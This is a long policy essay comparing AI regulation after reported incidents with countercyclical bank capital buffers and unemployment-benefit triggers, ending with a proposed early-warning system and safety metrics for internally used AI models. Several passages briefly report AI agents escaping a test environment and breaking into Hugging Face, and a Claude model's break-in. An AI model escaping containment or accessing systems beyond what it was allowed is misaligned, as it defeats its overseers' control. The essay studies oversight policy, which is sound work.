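Lawmakers loosened other parts of the AI Act too. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk, and moved AI in machinery to separate rules that the Commission has yet to write.

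Ministers openly said they wanted a more competitive Europe. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the law is part of a series of ten packages the Commission has proposed since February 2025 to simplify rules on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence. A quiet period in AI can't explain why the EU was also simplifying its chemicals rules.

Lobbying probably mattered as well. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed the delay for high-risk systems that November. It did not propose delaying the duties on general-purpose models, which the companies had also wanted postponed.

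Colorado's law covers similar ground to the EU's high-risk rules, including AI used in hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but said he had reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they moved the start date from February to June 2026. Politicians in both the EU and Colorado postponed these duties before anyone had to comply, so the delays can't have come from complacency after seeing the duties work.

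### New laws without a disaster

California and New York adopted their laws on frontier AI during the quiet period. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter California bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 three months later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Once it takes effect in January 2027, the law will still require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

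Both states acted mainly on forecasts of danger, which we wouldn't expect if only accidents led to regulation. But both ended up with weaker laws than their legislatures first passed. A serious accident might have saved the stricter versions, so the lack of one could have weakened the laws even though it didn't prevent them. At the federal level, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but Trump issued an executive order against such laws that December.

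The EU kept its timetable for the most capable models, whose developers have had legal duties since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and model access, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the delay for high-risk systems does not affect these powers.

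### Too few people to use the powers

The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for the European Commission, has grown little since its launch. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that two years later it had just over 140, including more than 40 in its safety unit. That unit has less than half the 100 people that the chairs of the code of practice wanted.

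The AI Office's safety and compliance units have 71 people in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission hopes to add about 40 in 2027, an increase of more than half. But the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) makes these posts subject to the budget and offers one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total. The Commission advertised the jobs in July with a September deadline, so the new staff will start well after the office gains the powers they are supposed to use.

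Britain has spent more on testing but passed fewer rules. Its AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, began with £100 million, more than twice the EU office's €46.5 million. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also reports that the institute avoided much of the usual bureaucracy, and that at least two EU staff moved there in 2025. The institute's annual budget is now about eight times CAISI's $10 million. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on such a body if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does.

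The institute kept its funding after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, so a change of government doesn't always weaken oversight. But Britain still has no dedicated AI law, and the institute lacks the AI Office's legal powers and depends on developers' cooperation. It does have the expertise that the AI Office is trying to hire.

### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

By early December 2026 governments had responded mostly with speeches, talks and bills.

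| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | In force since 2 August | Yes, under a law from 2024 |
| European Central Bank's demand for plans to handle threats from new AI models | Plans due by 31 October | No, it applies to banks |
| Trump's safety pact with AI companies | Requested in September | No, it is voluntary |
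| Commission investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Reportedly planned | Not yet |
| Bills in Congress on testing and kill switches | No vote | No |
| "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI | British proposal for 2027 | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Announced in September | No |

In the United States, the incident made existing proposals more urgent but did little else for them. A House committee had voted unanimously in June to put CAISI into law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The day after OpenAI's disclosure, he cited the incident at a hearing and again said that the centre needed close to $100 million. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it could use more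 money.

By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had its $10 million budget and no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials there had recently begun answering informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could suppress or soften the centre's findings, while others hope that it will gain influence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already described a plan to move three of the centre's senior staff. These changes came after the incidents, so a quiet period can't have caused them.

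Trump asked the companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will check their progress. Other bills did no better than Obernolte's. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post summarising New York Times reporting, that Representative Ted Lieu proposed a kill-switch law after the Hugging Face incident but could not find enough support. A bipartisan bill to require safety tests, drafted in April when Anthropic warned about Mythos, had also stalled.

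The Commission's new powers may not cover the kind of incident that alarmed people, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. If it does, the cases could establish how far the exemption extends. If the Commission loses on that point, only new legislation could bring such incidents under its powers.

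The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November. He wants countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI, and to accept independent checks and disclosure of incidents. Britain will promote it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Trump and President Xi Jinping of China also discussed AI in November, but Trump gave no details of the "joint guardrails" he said they had agreed on (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

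Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, has warned G20 governments in a letter that many countries lack effective procedures for releasing frontier models. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* describes the letter as a call to control the risks before release instead of relying on banks to contain them afterwards. The letter creates no duties for developers.

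It is too early to conclude that governments will not react. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Less than five months have passed since the Hugging Face incident. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. If Congress passes a strict AI law that year, it will be hard to separate the effect of the incidents from that of the election.

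### Did quiet matter at all?

Most of the loosening fits political change or rivalry better than complacency. The new American administration changed several policies together soon after taking office. Trump has argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States, and European leaders worry that Europe will have strict rules but no leading AI companies. People can make these arguments without believing that AI has become safer. Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax", and he continued to resist regulation after the summer's incidents.

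Companies don't always lobby for less oversight. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This may be partly self-interested, since a well-funded federal testing body might suit a large developer better than different rules in every state.

The best evidence that quiet did matter is in the EU's amending law itself. While postponing the duties for high-risk systems, lawmakers added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the ban on non-consensual images to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Under the same economic pressure, the same politicians tightened the law against visible harms while loosening it for mostly hypothetical ones. But few respectable companies would lobby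 for the right to make such images, so the bans were also easy to adopt.

### What a proper test would need

A better test would start with a stringency index for AI rules, like the one Ellis and colleagues built for banks. Researchers would have to record both the day lawmakers adopt a change and the day it takes effect, since the EU's delay postponed only duties that had not yet taken effect. They would also have to score each part of a law separately, because a single score for the EU's amending law would hide that it both postponed duties and added bans.

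The index would need a matching series on oversight, with the number of technical staff, their budget, and how many models they test each year. Current figures are too patchy to build one. The European Commission has published staff totals for the whole AI Office, including "more than 125" on an undated page, but many of those people work on promoting AI. Counting them all would make enforcement look about twice as large as it is.

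A quiet period for frontier AI is quiet everywhere at once, so even with good data, researchers would struggle to separate its effect from that of anything else that changed worldwide over the same years, such as AI's capabilities. Incidents that receive much more attention in some places than in others would help, just as local television coverage helped Gallagher study flood insurance.

Suppose that people in ten American states hear a great deal about an AI accident and people in ten similar states hear little. The first group of states passes six strict AI laws in the year before the accident and twelve in the year after, while the second group goes from six to nine. The general trend would then account for three of the first group's six extra laws, and local attention to the accident for perhaps the other three. Researchers could compare the groups again during the following quiet years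 to see whether the first also loosens its laws sooner. They would need to choose states with similar politics and lobbying, and to repeat the comparison over several accidents, since a difference of three laws could easily be chance.

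## How do countercyclical buffers and automatic stabilisers work, and have they worked?

Regulators are supposed to build up the countercyclical capital buffer in good years so that they can release it in bad ones. Releasing it seems to help, but most countries had not built one when the pandemic began in 2020. Automatic stabilisers, such as progressive taxes and unemployment insurance, avoid this problem because nobody has to decide when to use them. But a badly designed trigger can still fail, as America's extended unemployment benefits show.

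### From a credit gap to a capital requirement

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how regulators should set the buffer. (The committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres.) The process has five steps:

1. The regulator adds up all the credit that households and non-financial companies have taken on, and divides it by GDP. It counts loans from all lenders, because banks can suffer in a credit boom they didn't cause.
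2. It compares this ratio with its long-term trend, using only the data available at the time. The difference, in percentage points, is the credit-to-GDP gap.
3. It converts the gap into a suggested buffer, called the guide.
4. It chooses the actual buffer, taking account of the guide and any other information it finds useful.
5. It announces an increase up to 12 months in advance, to give banks time to raise the money. A cut takes effect immediately.

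The formula for the guide is:

guide = 0 if the gap is 2 points or less

guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8 if the gap is between 2 and 10 points

guide = 2.5% if the gap is 10 points or more

Suppose credit is 156% of GDP and its trend is 150%. The gap is 6 percentage points, so the guide is 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%. The percentage applies to risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital.

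A bank that falls short of the requirement can stay open, but it faces tighter and tighter limits on dividends and other distributions (Coelho and Restoy, 2024, *Capital buffers and the micro-macro nexus*).

The rules also deal with foreign competition. If Sweden sets a buffer, other countries' regulators should apply it to their own banks' Swedish loans. A bank with 60% of its loans in a country with a 2% buffer and 40% in a country with none therefore needs a buffer of 1.2%. Without this arrangement, foreign banks could undercut local ones, and a regulator might avoid raising the buffer for fear that local banks would lose business.

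The committee considered several other signals before choosing the credit gap. Low bank losses did badly because they occur in mild and dangerous booms alike, so they don't show how much risk is building up. A rule based on them would have required very high buffers early in an expansion.

### The first big test

About 85 jurisdictions have introduced a framework for the buffer since 2016, but only 17 had a positive rate when the pandemic began (Miettinen and Nier, 2025, *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, International Monetary Fund). The others, including the United States and Japan, had no buffer to release.

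| Jurisdiction | Rate before the pandemic, including announced increases | Cut in response | Rate left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.5% | 2.5 points | 0% |
| Norway | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2 points | 0% |
| Hong Kong | 2% | 1 point | 1% |
| Czech Republic | 2% | 1.5 points | 0.5% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| Germany | 0.25% | 0.25 points | 0% |
| United States | 0% | None possible | 0% |

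Some of these cuts only cancelled increases that had not yet taken effect, including all of Germany's buffer and half of Britain's. Because the notice period was long, regulators who had decided to raise buffers did not always have the capital in place in time.

Eleven of the 17 released everything they had, and the other six kept some or all of it. Before the pandemic, some economists worried that a release would achieve nothing because frightened banks would hold on to the money. Later research is more encouraging. Miettinen and Nier cite studies of Hong Kong, the euro area and Britain in which releases helped banks keep lending, especially banks with little capital to spare. In Europe and the United States, banks close to their limits cut lending more than banks with plenty of room.

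The British evidence is useful because the government's other relief policies did not cover new mortgages. Banks that received more relief from the buffer were more likely to keep making riskier loans. In a study of the wider EU, releases had larger effects in countries with less generous loan guarantees, as we would expect if guarantees and releases partly substitute for each other.

An earlier crisis also provides some evidence. Around 2008, Slovenia reduced its banks' capital requirements by nearly one percentage point on average. Firms whose bank had one point more spare capital after the change received 11% more credit.

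Even so, 2020 was an unusual test of buffer releases. Governments supported businesses and households on a huge scale, so banks lost far less than they might have, and many countries also restricted bank dividends. With heavier losses, the releases might have had less effect because banks would have been more afraid to lend, or more effect because more banks would have been close to their minimum capital requirements.

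### What Spain tried first

Spain had introduced a similar tool in 2000, ten years before Basel III. Its "dynamic provisions" made banks save money in years when few loans went bad and let them spend it in years when many did. In simplified form, the rule was:

yearly addition to the fund = (a × growth in lending) + (b × total lending) − money set aside for loans already going bad

b is the average yearly loss over an economic cycle, and a covers losses likely to be hidden in new loans. Both were higher for riskier kinds of lending. Suppose a bank has €1,000 million of loans, its lending isn't growing, and b is 1%. In a good year it needs €3 million for bad loans, so it adds €7 million to the fund. After five such years the fund holds €35 million. If bad loans then cost €30 million a year, the bank can draw €20 million in the first year but only the remaining €15 million in the second.

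Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena, José-Luis Peydró and Jesús Saurina studied the effects in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (2017). The rule required some banks to save more than others, because they made different kinds of loans. Many Spanish firms borrowed from several banks, so the researchers could compare how different banks treated the same firm. This largely rules out healthier customers as the only reason the banks differed.

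When the rule began, banks that had to set aside more reduced their lending, but firms could generally borrow elsewhere and came to little harm. During the crisis, firms found it much harder to switch banks. An early version of the paper reported that, in that period, an extra percentage point of capital buffer raised lending to a firm by 9 percentage points, the firm's employment by 6 points and its chance of survival by 1 point.

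But the buffer was far too small. The crisis eventually used it up, and in 2012 Spain had to borrow about €41 billion from its European partners to rescue its banks. The rule hadn't stopped the housing boom either.

Spain's formula had a clear advantage over Basel's guide because banks had to follow it. The fund kept growing in 2003 and 2004, even while the government was putting off action on the housing bubble. But in 2005, in the middle of the boom, Spain changed the formula. It raised the required contributions and lowered the ceiling on the fund, which slightly loosened the rule for most banks. Spain was adopting new international accounting standards at the time, so the change isn't clear evidence of complacency, but it does show that an automatic rule protects against neglect better than against a decision to rewrite it.

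### Why most buffers stayed at zero

Part of the problem was the credit gap. Using American data, Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011) that later revisions to the gap were often as large as the gap itself. Most of the error came from estimating the trend, not from corrections to the credit or GDP figures. Nobody can tell from today's data whether a recent rise in credit is the start of a boom or a lasting change, so the estimated trend shifts as new data arrive.

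Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina raised a different objection in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* (2011). Credit usually falls more slowly than GDP in a recession, so the credit-to-GDP ratio can rise just as the economy gets into trouble. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP, exactly on trend, and GDP then falls by 5% while credit and the trend stay the same. The ratio rises to about 158%, which is about 8 points above trend, and the guide goes from zero to roughly 1.8%. A regulator who followed it would demand more capital in a recession. The Basel Committee had warned against following the guide in this situation, but regulators still have to recognise when to ignore it.

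A boom can also keep the gap low for years after credit falls. Suppose a huge boom pulls the trend up to 190% of GDP, and credit then drops to 170%. The gap is −20 points. If the trend stays there, credit can grow by 22 points before the guide rises above zero. After 2008, many countries were in roughly this position for years. An EU official interviewed for *The open-endedness of macroprudential policy* (Stellinga, 2019) described countries where the gap was −25% and might take fifty years to close.

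The committee had told regulators to use their own judgement, so they didn't have to wait for the gap to rise. But Miettinen and Nier think many felt unable to act while it was deeply negative. The guidance made it easy to justify doing nothing, and a regulator who wanted to act had to argue against the best-known indicator.

*The Macroprudential Myth* (Kress and Zhang, 2024) observes that the Federal Reserve had never raised the US countercyclical buffer above zero since adopting it in 2013, despite the long expansion of the 2010s. A regulator who raises the buffer risks immediate complaints about slower growth and, like a politician, gets little credit for preventing a crisis.

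This inaction doesn't necessarily come from complacency, since a regulator can worry about a boom and still not trust its own timing. Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, said in 2021 that the central bank avoided such tools because it doubted it could always pick the right time to intervene. Whether the cause is complacency or doubt, banks enter the next crisis without a buffer.

### Why nobody wrote a stricter rule

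Stellinga reports that European bank supervisors originally wanted countercyclical rules to be automatic. One official explained that there is a strong incentive to "wait and see" in a boom, when most of the evidence suggests that nothing is wrong. An automatic rule would spare regulators from making an unpopular case each time.

They gave up the idea mainly because they couldn't find an indicator they trusted. Market prices are a poor early warning because they look most reassuring when investors are too optimistic. Indicators based on past crises may miss the next one. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors financial risks across the EU, planned to publish colour-coded maps of those risks but kept them internal. A policymaker told Stellinga that many of the indicators had turned green just when officials were most worried.

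Officials also worried about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. If banks knew which figure would trigger a higher requirement, they could shift their lending into forms that the figure didn't count. Leaving the decision to regulators is also risky, because investors might take an unexpected increase as a sign that regulators know of a coming crisis.

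Regulators therefore ended up with long lists of indicators and few instructions for using them. Britain's Financial Policy Committee, for example, had 18 core indicators but no stated rule for combining them. Stellinga argues that the lack of a workable rule explains this outcome better than bank lobbying alone.

Kress and Zhang would still prefer a formula that automatically raises the American buffer when indicators such as credit, property prices or the cost of insuring against default pass set levels. Regulators could override the formula, but it would give them a starting point other than zero. An automatic increase would also not reveal regulators' private fears. Their proposal would extend the buffer to all banks. At present it applies only to those with more than $250 billion in assets, so risky lending could move to the roughly 5,000 others.

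Economists don't agree on how strongly such a formula should react. *Robust design of countercyclical capital buffer rules* (Hecker, Jang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same type of rule in 12 models of the economy. In some models the best rule didn't respond to credit at all, while in others it responded aggressively. The rule that performed reasonably well across all 12 responded only mildly, and the best rule became milder as the researchers included more models. This is a good argument against large automatic swings in the requirement, but not against having a buffer, because the paper examined how much the requirement should vary rather than its average level.

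### Holding a buffer in normal times

Regulators have increasingly responded by adopting a positive neutral rate, which requires banks to hold a buffer even when risks look normal. Regulators can raise the buffer further in a boom and release it in a crisis, whatever the cause. This lets banks build the buffer early, without regulators having to predict a pandemic or prove that a bubble exists.

The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that had adopted this approach or were introducing it.

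| Target neutral rate | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| 2% | Britain, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
| 1% | Australia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, South Africa, Spain |
| 0.5% | Greece |

Some of these rates were still plans when the committee published the list. Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers* reports a separate count of 17 countries in the European Economic Area alone. In its current guidelines, *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the Basel Committee accepts the approach but doesn't require it.

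Greece's central bank found no excessive credit growth in the second quarter of 2026. Under the original approach it would probably have set the buffer at zero, but it kept the rate at 0.5%, according to tomanifesto.gr. The Czech Republic has set its buffer above its neutral rate because of strong lending and rising house prices. Jyotsna V reports in *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate* that the rate will rise to 1.5%, but not until 1 July 2027. A country that started from zero would have no countercyclical buffer during such a wait.

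Regulators still have to choose the neutral rate. The Dutch central bank based its 2% partly on Dutch banks' heaviest past losses, including about €12 billion around the 2008 crisis. It also wanted a buffer large enough that releasing it would make a difference. Britain used stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in an imagined crisis, along with past losses and academic research. The Bank of England estimates that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5–5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting credit, well above the 2.5% maximum in Basel's guide.

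The cost of such a buffer seems modest if banks have time to build it from their profits. In the studies that Miettinen and Nier cite, a one-point rise in capital requirements lowers the level of GDP by at most 0.02–0.35%. One study found that the buffer raised Swiss mortgage rates by 0.08 percentage points, or about 240 francs a year on a 300,000-franc loan. But a sudden increase in requirements for weak banks can reduce lending much more, so Miettinen and Nier would wait until banks are profitable before starting to build or rebuild the buffer.

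Britain and Sweden have also shown that a release need not be permanent. Both cut their buffers to zero in 2020 and had raised them to 2% by July 2023. A published neutral rate probably helps, because regulators can return to it without arguing for the level from scratch.

The approach still requires judgement. Regulators have to notice unusual danger before raising the buffer above the neutral rate, and they can still react too late. But if they do nothing, some protection is now in place.

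### Taxes and benefits that adjust themselves

Governments have much longer experience with automatic stabilisers than with countercyclical buffers. Automatic stabilisers protect household income and spending in a recession. For example, a progressive tax takes a larger share of higher incomes, so when someone's income falls, their tax bill falls by a larger percentage than their income.

Suppose people pay no tax on their first €10,000, 20% on the next €30,000 and 40% on anything above that. Someone who earns €60,000 pays €14,000. If their income drops to €50,000, they pay €10,000. They have lost €10,000 before tax but only €6,000 after it, so the tax system has absorbed 40% of the loss. Unemployment insurance can absorb more. If a worker loses a €3,000 monthly wage and receives €1,500 a month in benefits, the benefits replace half the lost income, ignoring tax.

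Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl estimated the combined effect of taxes and benefits in *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (2012). They used detailed household data to simulate two shocks in the United States and 19 EU countries. In the first, everyone's income before taxes and benefits fell by 5%. In the second, unemployment rose until total household income had fallen by the same amount.

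| Share absorbed by taxes and benefits | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage fall in everyone's income | 38% | 32% |
| Rise in unemployment | 47% | 34% |

Support for people's spending was smaller, at up to 30% of the shock in the EU and up to 20% in the United States, because some people would have used savings or borrowing to spend the same amount anyway. Protection varied a good deal within the EU and was generally weaker in eastern and southern countries. These figures come from simulations of tax and benefit rules, so they don't show how much shorter or milder an actual recession became.

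Automatic stabilisers have two advantages over the capital buffer. They respond to events that are easy to observe, such as a person losing a job, so nobody needs to forecast a recession. They are also useful in ordinary years, because taxes fund public services and unemployment benefits support people between jobs. Voters therefore have reasons to keep them even when they don't fear a crisis, whereas a capital buffer has little support during a boom.

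But taxes and benefits respond only after people start losing money, so they can limit the damage from a recession but don't prevent the risky lending that may have caused it. A rule meant to prevent a rare disaster has to take effect before the disaster happens.

### A trigger that switched itself off

In most American states, unemployment benefits normally last up to 26 weeks. In 1970 Congress created a programme that automatically extends them, usually by 13 weeks, when unemployment is high. This makes sense because jobs take longer to find in a recession, but the programme has often failed to start when needed or has stopped too early.

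The basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. A state must extend benefits if this rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. But people who use up their regular benefits no longer count toward the rate. Suppose 6,000 of a state's 100,000 insured workers are claiming, a rate of 6%. If 2,000 of them run out of benefits before finding work, the rate drops to 4%, below the threshold, and the extension may end even though those 2,000 people still need it.

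Since the early 1990s, states have been able to add a trigger based on total unemployment, which includes people who have run out of benefits. The rate must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. This fixes the first problem but not the second, because unemployment still has to be rising as well as high. If it jumps from 5% to 9% and stays there, the trigger turns off after about two years, even though unemployment is still 9%.

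| Year of high unemployment | Current rate | Rates in the previous two years | Rate needed | Benefits extended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 5% and 5% | 6.5% | Yes |
| Second | 9% | 5% and 9% | 6.5% | Yes |
| Third | 9% | 9% and 9% | 9.9% | No |

By the third year, 9% unemployment counts as normal under the trigger, so the extension ends even though no more people have jobs than in the first year. This was a real danger after the 2008 crisis, and in December 2010 Congress temporarily let states compare the current rate with the rates in three earlier years instead of two.

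Cost also kept many states from adopting the better trigger, because states normally pay half of extended benefits. In 2009 Congress temporarily took over nearly the whole cost, and many states then adopted the trigger, often only for as long as the federal money lasted.

Because the automatic programme was unreliable, Congress has passed separate emergency extensions in every recession since 1990. These can be generous, but they depend on politicians acting in time, so they are open to the delays the automatic system was supposed to prevent. The recession that began in July 1990 was over by March 1991, but Congress didn't pass its emergency programme until that November.

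### What to copy and what to leave behind

Anyone adapting these tools for another field should first ask what happens if officials do nothing. Under Basel's original rule, inaction left banks without a buffer, so banks that opposed one only needed regulators to keep waiting. With a positive neutral rate, inaction leaves the buffer in place. Banks can still lobby for a lower neutral rate, but they have to win a visible change.

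Designers should test the indicator on difficult cases before it becomes law. The credit gap performed well on data from past crises but poorly in the years after a huge boom, and America's benefit trigger performed poorly when high unemployment lasted. Both rules compared the present with a past that already included the problem. Designers could have found these faults by trying the rules on a few invented histories, including one in which conditions become bad and stay bad. They should also check who stops being counted, and whether the people being measured can change the figure without changing the danger.

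If no indicator passes these tests, small automatic adjustments around a safe default are probably better than a strict formula or complete discretion. Officials could override them, but should be required to publish their reasons and set an end date for the exception. It would make sense to require stronger reasons for lowering protection than for raising it, except in an emergency where the protection itself is doing harm.

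Releasing a bank's buffer is such an exception. Capital exists to absorb losses, and a bank that refuses to use it may cut off healthy businesses just when they need loans. But banks don't always use their protection when they're allowed to. Kress and Zhang describe how American banks hoarded cash and assets that were easy to sell in 2020, although the rules let them fall below the normal requirement and regulators publicly urged them to do so. The banks feared that investors would see lower holdings as a sign of weakness. An explicit release lowers the requirement for every bank, so one that uses its capital doesn't stand out.

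Different authorities also have to agree on the release. Coelho and Restoy point out that one regulator may cut the general buffer by a percentage point to support lending while another raises a bank's individual requirement by the same amount to keep that bank safe, which leaves the bank with no more capital to use than before. This conflict doesn't seem to have blocked releases in 2020, but a worse banking crisis would be a harder test of whether authorities can agree.

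Many safeguards outside banking, unlike capital, aren't used up in a crisis. Suspending inspections at a nuclear plant after an accident, for example, would make another accident more likely. The case for building up protection in good times may carry over to AI, but the case for relaxing it in bad times applies only to safeguards that do more harm than good in a crisis.

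## Could AI safeguards be tied to an indicator of rising risk?

Regulators could tie AI safeguards to an indicator of rising risk, but no current indicator is reliable enough to set them by formula. The best candidate is growth in AI capabilities, which researchers can measure only roughly. Rapid growth could still trigger a requirement that officials tighten safeguards or explain why they haven't.

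### What would count as a boom?

Bank regulators tied their countercyclical buffer to credit because credit tends to build up before banking crises. An AI rule needs a comparable indicator of rising risk. At least four candidates exist, and they gave conflicting readings in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview.

| Candidate | Evidence in April 2026 | What it suggested |
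|---|---|---|
| Time since the last serious incident | About five months since Anthropic disclosed the Chinese hacking campaign, if that counts as serious | Safeguards could start to relax |
| Capability growth | Anthropic's measure of progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 | Safeguards should tighten |
| Scale of deployment | Only vetted partners could use the new model | Little need to tighten |
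| Near misses | Nobody had yet noticed a Claude model's break-in in January | Nothing |

Time since the last incident is the easiest indicator to measure and probably the worst to use. A rule that relaxed safeguards with each quiet month would write complacency into policy. A countercyclical rule would instead require stronger safeguards the longer nothing went wrong. The finding that long calms tend to precede banking crises gives this approach some support. But a quiet year is also some evidence, though weak, that the risk is low, and developers would reasonably object to being penalized for every year without an accident.

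Near misses are more informative, but a rule based on the number reported would penalize the companies that look hardest for them. Scale of deployment matters because every extra user or agent adds another chance for something to go wrong. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, with no customers using them.

Capability growth is a useful indicator because more capable systems need more protection, even if nobody loosens a rule. But a general measure of capability may hide a jump in one dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks.

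Developers have tied testing to growth in effective compute before, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required full testing after a fourfold rise, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic counted months because it had no metric for those improvements. Its current policy requires a new published analysis when the company releases a model it judges "significantly more capable".

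### Mehta's early warning system

Mehta has worked out a detailed countercyclical system for the models that AI companies use internally, which are often their most capable and least regulated.

One part of the system handles warnings from company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators. They send reports to a government coordinator, which passes each one to one of four working groups. The groups cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group decides in advance what it will do in an emergency, such as cutting off a model's network access. In the United States, Mehta proposes that the Commerce Department's export-control agency receive the reports and CAISI evaluate them. Neither can force companies to report, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

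The other part sets safeguards using three metrics. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

The autonomy and reach scores each run from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 on autonomy if it is as autonomous as the most autonomous system so far, and 1 on reach if it reaches as many users and other systems as the most widely deployed one.

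Mehta defines Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) as testing hours weighted by the testers' independence and access. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers attack it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. Mehta doesn't give a formula for combining the results.

A high ECAR, low CRTH or low ARS leads to stronger safeguards, including network isolation, limits on tools, slower deployment and independent audits. The most important laboratories face stricter requirements, as the largest banks do.

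The countercyclical part is the Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast the combined ECAR of these laboratories' leading models is changing. Two faster signals supplement it: models crossing thresholds for dangerous abilities, and rising scores on tests of AI agents. Mehta doesn't specify how to weigh these inputs. As with the credit gap, the coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could still choose a different buffer.

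Because the index follows progress and not incidents, a serious accident could even lower it, if companies responded by pausing training.

### How the numbers work for one model

Mehta illustrates the system with a hypothetical research agent, Model X, that about 400 people use inside a large laboratory. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has broad access to tools but can't deploy code on its own, so its autonomy is 0.70. It also writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems, which raises its reach to 0.15.

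ECAR = 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The laboratory has disclosed only part of what the model can do with its tools, so Mehta uses the highest plausible values, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. The resulting score is about 6.4 × 10^25, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. The rule penalizes secrecy because a laboratory's score rises as it discloses less.

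| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

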